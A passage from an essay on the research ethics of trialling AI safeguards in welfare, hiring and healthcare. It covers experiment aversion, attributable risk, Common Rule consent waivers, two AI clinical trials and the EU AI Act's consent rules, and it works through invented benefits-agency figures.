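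Nobody has established how many people Rotterdam wrongly investigated. Recipients did not know whether the system had flagged them, so they had little chance of seeking redress.

A comparison with random selection would have shown the score's weakness. If a lottery finds nearly as many errors, the city should prefer the lottery, because it does not send investigators to young mothers more often than to anyone else. The city could stop using the score at any time. Its audit office warned in 2021 that the score could be biased, and the city has since suspended it.

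### The A/B illusion

These failures support an argument by the bioethicist Michelle Meyer and the psychologist Christopher Chabris that people are too suspicious of experiments and not suspicious enough of untested policies. In *New York Times Op-Ed on the A/B Illusion*, Meyer gives the example of a chief executive who wants employees to save more for retirement and thinks it might help to tell them what colleagues their own age are saving. The executive could add this to everyone's annual letter on a hunch, or leave it out of everyone's letter, and few people would mind. But if she sends each version to a random half of the staff to find out which works better, people may be outraged, even though she could have sent either version to everyone.

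Meyer uses the term "A/B illusion" for the tendency to object to a trial of a practice while accepting the same practice when it is introduced untested. The name comes from "A/B tests", in which companies compare two versions of a product. She limits her argument for testing to low-risk tests of a practice on the people it affects, where asking for consent would spoil the result. She also thinks an independent group should review such tests beforehand, and that the people involved should hear about them afterwards.

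In *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) looked for the illusion in 16 studies with 5,873 participants. Each participant read about one decision and rated it from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate). In the first study, a hospital director wants to prevent deadly infections by reminding doctors of standard precautions. One group read that the director prints the precautions on every doctor's badge, and another that the director hangs a poster of them in every treatment room. The rest read that the director randomly assigns patients to a doctor with a badge or a room with a poster. The badge averaged 3.93 and the poster 4.35, but the experiment averaged only 2.74.

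The researchers found a smaller effect in six of seven other settings. In one, about helping people out of extreme poverty, 35% of participants objected to the experiment, 24% to one of the policies and 11% to the other. In the seventh, about basic income, participants found the experiment about as acceptable as either policy.

People also applied a double standard about consent in their comments. In the four studies whose comments the researchers analysed, 18% of those who read about an experiment complained that nobody had asked or told the people affected. Fewer than 1% of those who read about a policy made the same complaint, although the policy was equally untested and neither story mentioned consent. Similarly, under research rules, a committee may require consent for a trial of the benefits agency's second check, but the agency does not need consent to use the check on every held file.

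### The dispute over the surveys

Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, argue that the surveys show people dislike particular policies, not experiments. In their example, 30% of people cannot eat dairy and another 30% cannot eat peanuts. Serving everyone a dessert with dairy would be a problem for 30% of people, as would serving everyone one with peanuts, but an experiment that assigned the two desserts at random would be a problem for 60%, even if nobody minded experiments.

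On this view, researchers should compare each person's opinion of the experiment with their opinion of the policy they like least. Each of Meyer's participants had rated only one option, so Dietvorst and colleagues estimated the comparison. They asked 99 new people to rate both policies in seven of the scenarios, measured the correlation between the two ratings, and used it to pair ratings in the original data. The average rating was 3.48 for the experiments and 3.44 for the least-liked policies, so the aversion disappeared.

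They had a different complaint about the hospital story, which was not among the seven. Readers learn only in the experiment version that the director has two ways to save lives and gives each patient just one. A reader might object to that without objecting to random assignment. This is a good point about the hospital story, but it applies less well to another of Meyer's scenarios, in which patients at a walk-in clinic see whichever doctor is free and each doctor prescribes a different drug. Chance already decides which drug a patient gets, yet participants rated an experiment lower.

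In *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) had 1,955 people rate both policies and the experiment, so they no longer had to estimate each person's least-liked policy. In four of five scenarios, the experiment scored lower than even participants' least-liked policy. About a quarter of participants objected to the experiment but to neither policy, which is hard to explain unless some people do dislike experiments. However, 37% ranked the experiment as the best of the three options.

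Later replications have not settled how common the reaction is. Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb* describes a project in which Nina Mazar, Christian Elbæk and Panagiotis Mitkidis repeated one of the original studies and ran six variations. They concluded in 2023 that the aversion was neither robust nor general. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) replied in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* that the direct repetition had reproduced it. The variations changed many details at once, so nobody can tell which change made the effect disappear. The reply convincingly defends the original result, but an effect that disappears when researchers change the scenario may not tell us much about real trials.

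Surveys about public policy find much more support for experiments. Dur, Non and colleagues (2024), in *Who's Afraid of Policy Experiments?*, surveyed 2,114 people broadly representative of Dutch voters. They described six policies with uncertain effects and asked about introducing each one, testing it or leaving things as they were. A majority approved of testing five of the six, and testing was the most popular option for four. But about a third of voters worried about unequal treatment, and about a third about the lack of informed consent.

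People may also be more willing to choose an experiment than to call it the most moral option. Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse (2025), in *Revealed preferences for policy experiments*, studied a German program that helps low-income households replace old refrigerators. When asked which way of promoting the program was morally most appropriate, 39% of one group picked a randomised experiment over using one method for everyone. When another group was asked what they would do if they were in charge, 61% picked the experiment. A third group had a real chance of deciding what happened to 200 households, and 72% of them chose the experiment, as did 67% of a separate group of 75 officials and welfare practitioners.

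The 72% may be too high as a guide to public opinion. Participants could earn money by later predicting which method worked better, so they had a reason to want the information. The stakes for the households were also low, since a worse letter might mean missing out on a subsidised refrigerator but would not leave them unable to pay rent. The Dutch and German results show that many people accept randomisation in public programs, but benefit applicants might not accept a trial that could delay their payments.

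Politicians and officials may be more reluctant than the public. In *Strengthening research preparedness for crises*, Norwegian government agencies report that it is easier to introduce a program of uncertain value on a large scale than to phase it in so that researchers can study it. Policymakers want to show that they are acting, and they worry that the public will reject randomisation. Researchers may be able to ease this worry. Dur and colleagues also surveyed 126 Dutch politicians and told half of them what voters thought before asking for their own views. Those who learned that voters liked experiments more than they had expected became more favourable towards experiments themselves.

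A disappointing result could also discourage officials from running further trials, either because they dislike the answer or because they do not trust the study. In *Toward an Understanding of the Political Economy of Using Field Experiments*, Briscese and List (2026) plan to distinguish between these explanations with a survey that gives some policymakers extra information about how reliable the study's methods were.

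### When the system would go ahead anyway

Meyer's argument is strongest when an organisation will use a system whatever a committee decides. Refusing the trial then exposes everyone to the system and removes the best chance of discovering any harm it does.

Suppose the benefits agency has decided to use the second check on all 700 files it holds each month, but a committee asks it to start with a random half of them for three months. In that time, the half without the check will include 525 wrongful holds. If the check halves the number of wrongful holds, it would have prevented about 262 of these. If a hold lasts six weeks, people who are owed money will wait about 1,575 weeks longer in total than if the agency had used the check on every file.

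But the check might release nobody and add a week to every hold. If the agency used it on every file for a year, the 4,200 people wrongly held would wait an extra 4,200 weeks between them. A trial would add 525 weeks before the agency saw the results and dropped the check, which is 3,675 fewer. With these invented figures, a trial does less harm on average than untested deployment if there is more than a 30% chance that the check is useless in this way. If the agency would otherwise take four years to notice, about as long as Robodebt lasted, a 9% chance is enough.

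The calculation assumes that the agency acts on what it learns. A trial protects people only if somebody is willing and able to stop the system when the results are bad. Robodebt's managers carried on for years despite warnings from lawyers and the tribunal, so they might have ignored a trial's results too.

The reason the system would be used without a trial also matters. If a new law requires the agency to use the check from January, a committee can treat that as a fact and ask for the safest way to start. But if the agency's director says she will use the check on everyone unless the committee approves her trial, she is creating the danger she wants the committee to avoid. The committee may still decide that the trial is the lesser harm, but it should not treat her choice as beyond her control.

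Refusing a trial of a safeguard can also mean that nothing changes. The agency's AI would keep holding 350 sound applications a month, and nobody would find out whether the second check could have released half of them. A committee that looks only at the risks of the check would miss this. How much of the remaining harm should count against a trial depends on attributable risk, which is the harm the trial adds to what the same people would have faced without it.

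### When the alternative is no system

Meyer accepts that an organisation can also give up the practice altogether. If Facebook adjusted its news feed to swing an election, she writes, the right response would be to stop it. An experiment might show how well the manipulation worked, but people can object to the manipulation without knowing that.

The same reasoning applies to Robodebt. The government could have randomly assigned people to income averaging or a manual check to learn how often averaging was wrong. But it would have sent people in the averaging group demands for money it had no legal right to collect. It could have learned much of this from the old files without harming anyone.

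Rotterdam could also have investigated people without using a score, either when it had specific evidence or by choosing a small number at random. A trial of two versions of the score would have compared two ways of ranking people by their family life and language skills, but it would not have answered the more important question of whether the city should rank people this way at all. In 2022, benefit recipients and their advocates on an advisory council in Amsterdam raised this objection to that city's Smart Check algorithm and called for an end to the whole experiment.

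Doing without a fraud detection system is more attractive when there is little fraud to find. The Amsterdam council estimated that around 3% of applications were fraudulent. Catherine Holmes, who led the Robodebt inquiry, wrote in the preface to its report that the evidence showed very little welfare fraud in Australia (excerpted in Tasmanian Times, *Report*, 2023). If 3% of applicants are cheating, a system that flags 10% of applicants will be wrong about seven in ten of those it flags, even if it catches every cheat. A safeguard can reduce these errors, but an agency should first ask whether searching for fraud this way is worth the harm.

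Politicians will sometimes demand action on fraud whatever the numbers show, and then it is better to have a tested system than an untested one. But a pilot can itself make a bad system harder to stop, because staff learn to use it, the vendor gets a contract and ministers start to count on the savings. Robodebt began as a pilot inside a budget measure, and the government expanded it in later budgets. Stopping it would have meant giving up savings that the Royal Commission found were unrealistic from the start.

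The surveys on the A/B illusion cannot settle cases like these, because Meyer and colleagues deliberately chose policies that most people found acceptable. Someone who rejects both the Rotterdam score and a trial of it is consistent, and so is a committee that refuses a trial because it thinks the agency should not use the system at all. But the committee's refusal protects people only if the agency then leaves the system switched off.

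## Who bears the risk, and how much is too much

An ethics committee reviewing a trial has to work out whom the trial could hurt and how badly. In many trials of AI safeguards, researchers give the tool to a caseworker, recruiter or clinician, whose decisions affect a claimant, job applicant or patient. Research rules protect "human subjects", and the person affected by the decision does not always count as one.

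### The caseworker and the applicant

The Common Rule counts people as human subjects if they receive the intervention under study and researchers obtain information about them, or if researchers use their identifiable data. HHS's *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021), the rule's official text, defines intervention to include changing someone's environment.

Suppose the university economist wants to know how caseworkers respond to the second check. She gives it to half of them, times their work, records how often they follow its advice and asks whether they trust it. The caseworkers are clearly human subjects. A committee would ask whether they can refuse to take part without annoying their manager, and whether the manager will find out who overrode the check most often. Both questions are sensible, because a caseworker who refuses or often overrides the check could lose a promotion.

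Whether the applicants are research subjects depends on what the economist measures. If she counts wrongful holds, she is collecting information about people whose treatment she has changed, so they are subjects too. If she studies only the caseworkers' speed and opinions, the applicants may fall outside the definition, although the check affects their payments in the same way. A committee could then protect the caseworkers without ever asking how long a family might go without money. The economist would also face fewer questions if she didn't count wrongful holds, even though leaving them out would make the study worse.

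In 2014 the Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP), which advises HHS, described a similar case. Researchers assign school counsellors one of two checklists for spotting child abuse and judge the checklists only by interviewing and surveying the counsellors. SACHRP concluded that the students are not research subjects, because the researchers collect no information about them. Yet a student whose abuse goes unnoticed has far more to lose than a counsellor who answers a survey. SACHRP also said that a committee may wish to consider the risks to people in the students' position.

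When researchers do collect data on the people affected, SACHRP suggests asking whether those people would have had the same treatment without the research. In its example, a trial trains psychiatric staff to restrain patients less often and counts how often they use restraint. The patients are subjects because the research changes their care. By this test, applicants are subjects whenever the economist counts wrongful holds, even if she sees only totals.

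McRae, Weijer and colleagues (2011), in *Who is the research subject in cluster randomized trials in health research?*, take the narrower view that patients do not become subjects just because researchers try to improve how doctors work. The doctors still have a duty to act in each patient's interest, which protects the patient from a bad intervention. Patients do become subjects if researchers deal with them directly, use their identifiable data or test a new way of delivering care on them. McRae and colleagues worry that a broader definition would have no clear limit and that the extra paperwork could make useful trials impractical.

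This argument is reasonable for doctors but much weaker for caseworkers and recruiters, whose loyalties are divided. A trial of human review also tests whether the professional catches the machine's errors, so the researchers cannot assume that the professional will protect anyone.

SACHRP's *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022) recommends that committees identify and reduce risks to people outside the definition of a human subject, provided those risks are more than minimal. One precedent it cites is the Tuskegee study, after which the US government made reparations to 22 wives, 17 children and two grandchildren who had probably caught syphilis as a result of the men's infections. The recommendation is only advice. The Common Rule's approval criteria mention only risks to subjects, although institutions must have procedures for reporting unexpected problems that involve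 risks to "subjects or others". For a trial of a safeguard, the simplest course is to treat decision subjects as human subjects, whatever data the researchers collect.

### Whose daily life?

A trial poses minimal risk if the harm it might cause is no greater or more likely than the harm people face in daily life or a routine examination. A committee can more easily waive consent for such a trial.

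US research regulations define minimal risk by comparison with the risks of daily life or of routine physical or psychological examinations. The comparison with examinations does not help much when the harm is a loss of income, since routine examinations do not cause one. Reviewers are left with the comparison with daily life, but the definition does not specify whose daily life to use.

The invented benefits agency wrongly holds payments for 3.5% of applicants. This is an ordinary risk for people who depend on benefits, so a trial that gave them a 3% chance of a wrongful hold might count as minimal risk. Few people with a steady salary face a 3% chance that next month's pay will not arrive, so the same trial is well above the minimal-risk threshold when measured against their daily lives.

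The older federal rules give some support to measuring risk against the subject's own life. McRae and colleagues quote a 1974 regulation under which research put people at risk if it increased "the ordinary risks of daily life", including the recognised risks of a chosen occupation. On this view, a miner already accepts dangers that a clerk does not. But benefit applicants, unlike miners, do not choose to face the risk of an agency's mistakes. The current rules on research with prisoners, in a separate part of the same regulation, refer to the daily lives of healthy persons.

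The risks of a benefit trial are better judged against the daily life of a healthy person with a secure income than against the applicants' own lives. If their own lives were the standard, an agency that wrongly held 20% of payments could run riskier trials than one that wrongly held 1%, because its applicants already face that harm more often. That standard would also fit badly with the HHS regulation, which requires additional safeguards when subjects are likely to be vulnerable to pressure, for example because they are poor.

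A committee should judge the size of the harm by the applicants' circumstances. A week's delay that barely affects someone with savings may cause someone without savings to miss a rent payment.

A trial that poses more than minimal risk can still go ahead if the committee finds the risks reasonable. The Common Rule sets no numerical limit on risk, so the committee has to judge how much is too much.

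### The harm a trial adds

Attributable risk includes only the harm a trial adds. Similarly, under the Common Rule, committees should consider only risks that result from the research, not the risks of treatment that subjects would receive anyway.

Suppose the benefits agency runs a live pilot with 2,600 applicants and uses the second check for half of them. Among the 1,300 without the check, the AI will hold about 91 payments, about 46 of them wrongly. The AI would have held the same payments without the trial, so the attributable risk for this group is zero, even though the errors may look alarming in the results.

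The trial can harm only the 1,300 applicants who get the check. If the check works as hoped, it will spare about 23 of them a wrongful hold. If it releases nobody and adds a week to every hold, 91 people will wait a week longer, including 46 who are owed money.

Suppose a second agency has no AI, and its caseworkers wrongly hold 1% of applications. It brings in the same AI for a trial with 1,300 applicants. There will again be about 46 wrongful holds, but only 13 would have happened without the AI, so the trial causes about 33.

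| 1,300 applicants with | Wrongful holds in the trial | Wrongful holds without the trial | Effect of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing AI, no second check | 46 | 46 | None |
| Existing AI, check works | 23 | 46 | 23 fewer wrongful holds |
| Existing AI, check only causes delay | 46 | 46 | 46 wrongful holds last a week longer |
| New AI brought in for the trial | 46 | 13 | 33 more wrongful holds |

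These figures depend on what would have happened without the trial. If the agency had been about to use a working check for everyone, keeping it from 1,300 people would cause about 23 wrongful holds. A committee should ask for evidence of the agency's plans, such as a contract or a budget. If the attributable risk is zero, the 46 wrongful holds are not a reason to refuse the trial, but the agency is still responsible for them.

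According to SACHRP, some committees treat the risks of standard care as research risks and others do not. The 2014 advice to HHS describes an imagined trial in 100 Indonesian villages. Some villages get misoprostol, a cheap drug for bleeding after childbirth, and the others continue without it, as is normal there. Women in the villages without the drug face the danger of untreated bleeding, but they would have faced it without the trial too. The trial adds the risks of the drug, particularly if a woman takes it while still pregnant.

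Counting all of them can make a trial of a safeguard look as dangerous as the faulty system it is meant to fix. But a committee can also make the opposite mistake of assuming that a trial adds no risk because both options are ordinary practice. SACHRP's other example is a trial that assigns intensive care units to use either antibiotic ointment or antibacterial soap against staph infections. Both are standard, but one may work less well. If a unit that would normally have used the better product is assigned the other one, the trial has put its patients at added risk.

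### A late payment, a lost job and a missed diagnosis

A committee also has to consider how severe the added errors are, whether anyone can reverse them and how much damage a delay does.

A late benefit payment can cause harm that paying the full amount later does not undo, such as an eviction or interest on an emergency loan. The harm also does not grow evenly with time. A three-day delay may make little difference, but in the fifth week the landlord may go to court. The committee should ask about the longest delay as well as the average, because an average can hide a long delay. If a check delays 99 payments by one day and one payment by 60 days, the average delay is only about 1.6 days.

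A benefits applicant notices when the money does not arrive, but a rejected job-seeker usually learns only that the employer chose someone else, and has no reason to suspect the software. If the employer discovers the mistake a month later, it cannot give that person the job without taking it from the one it hired, though it could offer an interview for the next vacancy. An employer's argument that the trial does no overall harm because somebody still gets the job is weak if the errors keep falling on the same group, or if many employers use the same software and it rejects the same person each time.

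A missed diagnosis can do more harm than a wrong decision about benefits or a job. A day's delay that a benefits applicant might barely notice could kill a patient with sepsis. However, when the AI fails to raise an alert, the patient is harmed only if the doctors also miss the illness or act too late. The risk rises if doctors trust the alerts and stop looking for themselves.

A committee could reasonably accept a 5% chance of a two-day payment delay but refuse a 0.1% chance of a missed case of sepsis. A benefits agency could reduce the harm of a delay by advancing part of the money, but a hospital has no equivalent for a missed diagnosis.

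### Effects beyond the trial

Under section 46.111(a)(2) of the Common Rule, committees "should not consider" the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings. This exclusion does not cover every delayed harm. An eviction caused by a hold during the trial is a harm of the trial, even if it happens eight months after the hold. The exclusion does cover harm to another state's applicants if that state reads the results, buys the second check and uses it badly.

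Critics object that the exclusion leaves out group harm, which people suffer because they share a characteristic with those studied, whether or not they took part. Doerr and Meeder (2022), in *Big Health Data Research and Group Harm*, argue that AI research makes such harm more likely because it finds patterns in groups that organisations then build into widely used tools. People who never joined a study could get the wrong diagnosis or lose benefits because of its findings.

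Their main example is a tool that used the past cost of patients' care to identify the sickest. Black patients had had less access to care, so their costs understated how ill they were. Correcting this would have raised the percentage of Black patients receiving additional help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The example shows how serious group harm can be, but the exclusion did not cause it. A pathologist points out in Relias Media's *IRBs Are Reviewing Artificial Intelligence Research, Outside Expertise Needed* that hospitals used the tool to manage cases, so no ethics committee reviewed it.

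PRIM&R, an association of research ethics professionals, describes a better example in *AI and the “downstream” risks of research*. A 2017 facial recognition study used social media photos of openly gay people to train an algorithm to recognise sexual orientation. Critics feared that repressive governments could use such a tool against people who had not come out. A committee that followed the exclusion would have had to ignore this danger, which was probably much greater than any risk to the people in the photos.

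In *Ethics in Field Experimentation*, McDermott and Hatemi (2020) discuss experiments that harm people outside the group being studied, for instance by affecting an election or inciting an uprising. They propose a new principle of research ethics, "respect for wider communities". According to Brown University (2020), where McDermott works, they want professional associations, journals and research institutions to set new requirements for large field experiments.

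They identify a gap in the rules, but much of the harm they describe comes from running the experiment, not from later use of its findings, so the exclusion does not apply to it. For example, if caseworkers spend their mornings on the files in the trial, other applicants may wait longer. A committee can already consider those applicants, as SACHRP recommends.

The exclusion also skews the comparison of risks and benefits. A committee may count the importance of the knowledge as a benefit, although that too depends on what people later do with it. In the University of Washington's guidance on AI research, the risks include harm to individuals in a clinical setting, while the benefits include improvements to medical care in general. A committee could count all the future applicants that a trial of the second check might help and ignore those it might hurt.

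The best defence of the exclusion is that committee members are unelected, and knowing how to protect research subjects does not qualify them to decide how a state should look for benefit fraud. If committees could judge such questions, they might block a trial because they disliked the policy or feared what the results would show. Opponents of automated fraud detection might welcome this power, but a committee with different politics could use it to stop a trial that would have exposed a bad system.

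Long-range effects are also hard to predict because they depend on other people's decisions. SACHRP discusses a study of aggression in the younger brothers of teenagers with criminal records. It thinks a review committee should consider whether the study could stigmatise their families, which would be a direct effect. But it thinks the possibility that politicians might respond by putting such families under surveillance is too speculative to consider.

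Albert Jonsen, a member of the commission that wrote the Belmont Report, warned in an interview that Doerr and Meeder quote that giving more weight to justice could make the good of the community a justification for research, which he called "a slippery slope". He was not talking about the exclusion, but the same concern applies. A committee that counted every effect on society might approve a trial that harmed a few hundred applicants because it promised to help millions.

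Specialists disagree about how binding the exclusion is. Margaret Levi of Stanford, who proposes a separate review of effects on society, told Relias Media that the law prohibits committees from considering them. Doerr and Meeder have met research ethics professionals who agree, and others who think "should not" gives committees some discretion. The wording slightly supports the second view, since the Common Rule generally uses "shall" for what a committee must do. Little is known about what committees do in practice, so Doerr and Meeder recommend a survey.

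The case for the exclusion is convincing when the effects are distant, such as other states possibly copying the policy, but weaker when the organisation has already planned the next step. If the vendor's contract puts the second check in every office as soon as the trial succeeds, reviewers need little speculation to see who will be affected.

Even under the strict reading, a committee can address some group harm, because some of it will appear during the trial. Suppose the check halves wrongful holds overall but cannot read payslips in foreign languages, so applicants who submit them wait an extra week. The committee must already consider that delay because it is a risk to subjects. It can require the economist to report errors and delays separately for these applicants, so that the officials who decide whether to use the check everywhere will know which applicants it works badly for.

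## Consent, notice and refusal

After a committee judges a trial's risks acceptable, it must still decide what the people affected should know and whether they can refuse. Consent means a person agrees to take part before the trial affects their case. Notice means the person learns that a trial is under way, whether or not anyone asks them to agree. A usable right to refuse means the person can stay out of the trial or leave it without losing the benefit, job or treatment they came for.

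An organisation can seek consent, give notice or allow refusal without doing the other two. The benefits agency could mention its trial of the second check in every letter but give applicants no way to avoid it. It could let anyone ask for a caseworker to reread their file but never mention the trial, so few people would know they had a reason to ask. It could also have every applicant sign a form warning that it will not process unsigned applications, which would look like consent even though nobody who needed the money could refuse.

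When a committee waives consent, participants can also lose notice and the chance to refuse, even if the reasons for the waiver are unrelated to either.

### Why free consent is hard to get

An applicant who depends on a payment may agree to anything the agency asks. The agency can promise that refusing will not affect the decision, but she cannot check this. If the AI has held her file for possible fraud and she declines a further check, a caseworker may also suspect she is hiding something. A job-seeker may worry that refusing an AI interview will make him seem difficult, and a patient may worry that refusing will annoy the nurses.

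Asking for consent can also bias the results, because people who agree differ from people who don't. Suppose the agency asks the 700 applicants whose files its AI holds each month. Of the 350 whose files it holds wrongly, 80% agree to the trial, but only 40% of the other 350 do. The trial then has 420 people, and two-thirds of them had their files held wrongly, compared with half of all the applicants asked.

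Suppose the check releases half of the wrongful holds and a tenth of the correct ones. Among the volunteers, it would release 140 sound files and 14 improper ones, so 9% of its releases would be mistakes. Among all 700, it would release 175 sound files and 35 improper ones, so 17% would be mistakes. From the volunteers' results, the agency would think the share of mistaken releases was about half what it is.

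The bias could also hide harm to applicants. Some people will not answer the letter because they are ill, read the language poorly or have moved. If the agency treats silence as refusal, the trial will leave out people whom the check may serve especially badly.

### When a committee may waive consent

Section 46.116(f) of the Common Rule lets a committee waive consent if the study meets five conditions:

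1. The research poses no more than minimal risk.
2. The researchers could not practicably do it without the waiver.
3. If they use identifiable information, they could not practicably do the research without it.
4. The waiver will not harm the subjects' rights or welfare.
5. Where appropriate, the researchers will give subjects relevant information afterwards.

The practicability condition for waiving consent is met only if the researchers could not practicably do the study while seeking consent. Extra paperwork alone does not make a study impracticable. A committee can also alter consent instead of waiving it, for example by letting researchers leave out a detail that would change how people behave.

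Section 46.116(e) provides a separate consent waiver for research on public benefit programs, and it is easier to obtain. It applies when state or local officials run the study or must approve it. The committee can grant the waiver if it finds that the research would be impracticable without it, even if the risk is more than minimal.

A live pilot of the second check probably exceeds minimal risk if the check might add a week to a payment hold and the committee measures that risk against the daily life of someone with a secure income. The pilot would then fail the general test, but a state agency could still get the benefit-program waiver by showing that volunteers would bias the results. The easier waiver therefore covers the people a late payment would hurt most. A committee does not have to grant the waiver, and could make notice and a right to refuse conditions of approval.

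### Two trials without patients' research consent

*Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the design of VITAL-MD, a trial of software that predicts cardiac arrest on the general wards of four university hospitals in South Korea. The software turns four vital signs into a score for the risk of an arrest within 24 hours, and a high score alerts the hospital's rapid response team. The hospitals switched to the software one after another, in random order, between April 2025 and March 2026. The researchers planned to include about 72,700 patients and expect their first results in 2027.

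The ethics committees of all four hospitals waived consent. Kim and colleagues gave three reasons:

- The trial posed minimal risk, because the software supplements standard care and staff do not have to act on its alerts.
- The waiver would not harm patients' rights or welfare, because they would still have access to standard care.
- Asking each patient was not feasible in such a large study and might have biased it, since it was meant to cover all inpatients.

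Korean law governs the trial, but these reasons correspond to three of the Common Rule's conditions. The feasibility argument is convincing because hospitals change their alert systems for whole wards at a time, and many ward patients are too ill to work through a consent form.

The claim of minimal risk is less convincing. Kim and colleagues also say that the software replaces the hospitals' conventional warning scores, with its threshold set to produce about as many alerts as before. This changes which patients trigger an alert, so the software might miss someone the old score would have caught. The researchers hope to reduce cardiac arrests among high-risk patients by 40%, from 6.7% to 4%. If alerts can prevent that many arrests, some patients the software misses could have arrests that an alert would have prevented. The committees had good reason to expect a benefit, because an earlier,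 non-randomised study had linked the software to 35% fewer deaths in hospital, but that does not make the risk minimal.

None of the three reasons is an argument against telling patients. Patients do not see the scores or know which group their hospital is in, so they are unlikely to find out about the software on their own. A poster on each ward or a paragraph in the admission papers would have cost little and would not have changed who was in the study. A right to refuse would have been harder to arrange, because the hospital would have had to go back to the old warning score for any patient who objected to the software.

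Patients have somewhat more control in TRICORDER, a British trial of a stethoscope that uses AI to look for heart failure, an irregular heartbeat and signs of valve disease. Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2025) describe the trial in *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*. They planned to recruit up to 200 general practices in north-west London and north Wales and give the stethoscope to a random half of them. Doctors and nurses decide when to use it. The leaders of each practice give written consent to the research, while patients consent verbally to the examination, as they would to any other.

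The researchers do not ask patients to consent to the research, on the grounds that regulators have approved the stethoscope for ordinary care and clinicians use it only for its approved purpose. A research ethics committee agreed.

A patient can therefore refuse the stethoscope. But she may agree to an examination without knowing that her practice was randomly chosen to receive the device or that researchers will analyse her records. A patient at a comparison practice is even less likely to find out about the study, because nothing about her visit changes. Regulatory approval is a good reason to think the stethoscope is reasonably safe, but it doesn't determine what patients should know about the study.

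TRICORDER would probably meet the Common Rule's conditions more easily than VITAL-MD. The recording takes 15 seconds, and the clinician decides what to do about the result. A false alarm might lead to an unnecessary blood test, and a false all-clear might delay a diagnosis, though the clinician can still investigate. A consent form would take far longer than the recording, and clinicians might not use the stethoscope if it meant doing the paperwork. The trial would then no longer show how they use it in ordinary work.

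The two research teams also differed in how they involved patients. Kelshiker and colleagues consulted a patient steering group and a heart failure charity and surveyed more than 10,000 patients. Kim and colleagues involved no patients or members of the public, citing the waiver of consent as one reason. That reasoning seems backwards, since patients who will not be asked individually have more need of someone to represent them when researchers design the trial.

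### What patients learn about the AI

Even when researchers ask for consent, they may say little about the AI. *Informed Consent Disclosures and Minimum Requirements in AI Clinical Trials* (Su, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) examined consent documents from 114 trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, the American trial registry. In 58% of the trials, the documents did not disclose the type of AI or what it was for. Only 30% of the public registry entries omitted the AI method, so some researchers had told the registry more than they told their participants.

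The 58% figure combines two omissions, one more serious than the other. A patient can decide sensibly without knowing whether a program is a neural network, but she needs to know that it will help choose her treatment.

About 18% of the 114 documents did not mention risks. Only 14% were both short enough to read in about ten minutes and written below a college reading level, and documents for riskier trials were no easier to read. Every document gave participants the right to withdraw, but 45% did not explain what would happen to their data if they did. Only four let participants choose what would happen to it.

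Su and colleagues propose 15 minimum requirements, including stating the AI's role and how much it decides by itself, giving risks as much prominence as benefits, and telling participants about important changes to the system during the trial. Four experts reviewed the list. The study did not test whether participants understood the documents, and staff may have explained more in person. It also could not cover trials like VITAL-MD, which have no consent documents.

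In *Ethical standards for AI clinical trials*, AIM, a research group at Massachusetts General Hospital, accepts that many AI trials will qualify for a waiver of consent, but argues that researchers should at least tell patients when a trial uses their data and may affect decisions about their care. AIM concludes that patients have a right to know when an AI system under investigation informs their care, because AI often works out of their sight and nobody fully understands the risks yet, including how clinicians respond to its output.

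This is a good argument for notice, and it also casts doubt on some waivers, because a committee should hesitate to call risks minimal when they are poorly understood. However, AIM goes too far in suggesting that disclosure preserves patients' right to determine how and by whom decisions about their care are made. A patient who learns about the AI but cannot avoid it has no more control over the decision than before.

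In *Ethics of Autonomous AI Clinical Trials*, Nichol, Youssef and colleagues ran a Delphi study, in which researchers question a panel in several rounds to find out where its members agree. They invited 24 people, and 14 joined, including two patient advocates and specialists in eye care, AI, bioethics and health policy. Twelve answered the first survey, 10 answered the second and 13 took part in a final online meeting.

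The panel considered a real trial of software that screens young people with diabetes for eye disease without a specialist. In the second survey, at least 80% of respondents agreed with nine statements, including that researchers should compare the software with an ophthalmologist's care, that trials should establish how risks fall on different populations, and that patients need clearer ways to contribute to the evaluation of AI tools.

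The statement on consent was narrower than AIM's position. It was that patients should understand that researchers are using their data for clinical trials and might use it for other purposes, such as developing drugs. It did not cover whether patients could refuse the AI. The panel split over whether evaluating AI differs significantly from evaluating other medical interventions. Only ten people responded, so 80% agreement means eight people, and the results are more useful as a list of concerns than as a measure of expert opinion.

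### Article 61 of the EU AI Act

Article 61 of the EU AI Act requires consent for real-world tests under Article 60. Article 60 covers tests of high-risk systems, such as those for recruitment and public benefits, outside regulatory sandboxes (schemes in which a regulator supervises a trial). The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for these rules.

Subjects must give their consent freely before they take part. They must first receive concise, clear and understandable information about:

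- the nature and aims of the test, and any inconvenience it may cause them
- the conditions of the test, including how long they will take part
- their right to refuse, and to withdraw at any time without detriment and without giving a reason
- how to ask for the AI's predictions, recommendations or decisions to be reversed or disregarded
- the test's EU-wide identification number and a contact for further information.

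The organisation must date and document the consent and give the subject a copy.

Article 61 of the EU AI Act does not waive consent when a test is low risk or consent is impracticable to obtain. Article 60 makes an exception for law enforcement when asking for consent would prevent the test. Even then, neither the test nor its outcome may have any negative effect on the subjects, and the organisation must delete their personal data afterwards. A police force could use this exception for a shadow test, but hardly for a live pilot that might lead officers to question the wrong person. A benefits agency that checks claims as an administrative matter probably could not use it.

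The Act defines a subject as a person who "participates in testing in real-world conditions". In a trial of the second check, an agency might claim that only its caseworkers participate, since they use the software and applicants only send in forms. It could then get signed consent from its staff but not from the applicants. Subjects' right to have a decision reversed counts against this reading, because a caseworker would have little use for it.

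That right and the protection against detriment may matter more to applicants than the signature. If people who refuse the check have to wait four weeks longer for a caseworker, they are worse off for refusing, and the agency has not met the requirement. Reversal has limits, because an agency can disregard a bad recommendation after someone complains but can't undo the week a family has already waited.

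The European approach introduces volunteer bias. An agency can reduce it by giving a short explanation and answering questions quickly, so that few people refuse even though refusing is easy, and by publishing how many did. If only 2% refuse, their absence can hardly change the result. A 40% refusal rate would be important evidence about how people view the check, and the agency would have it before the trial began.

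### A choice of interviewer

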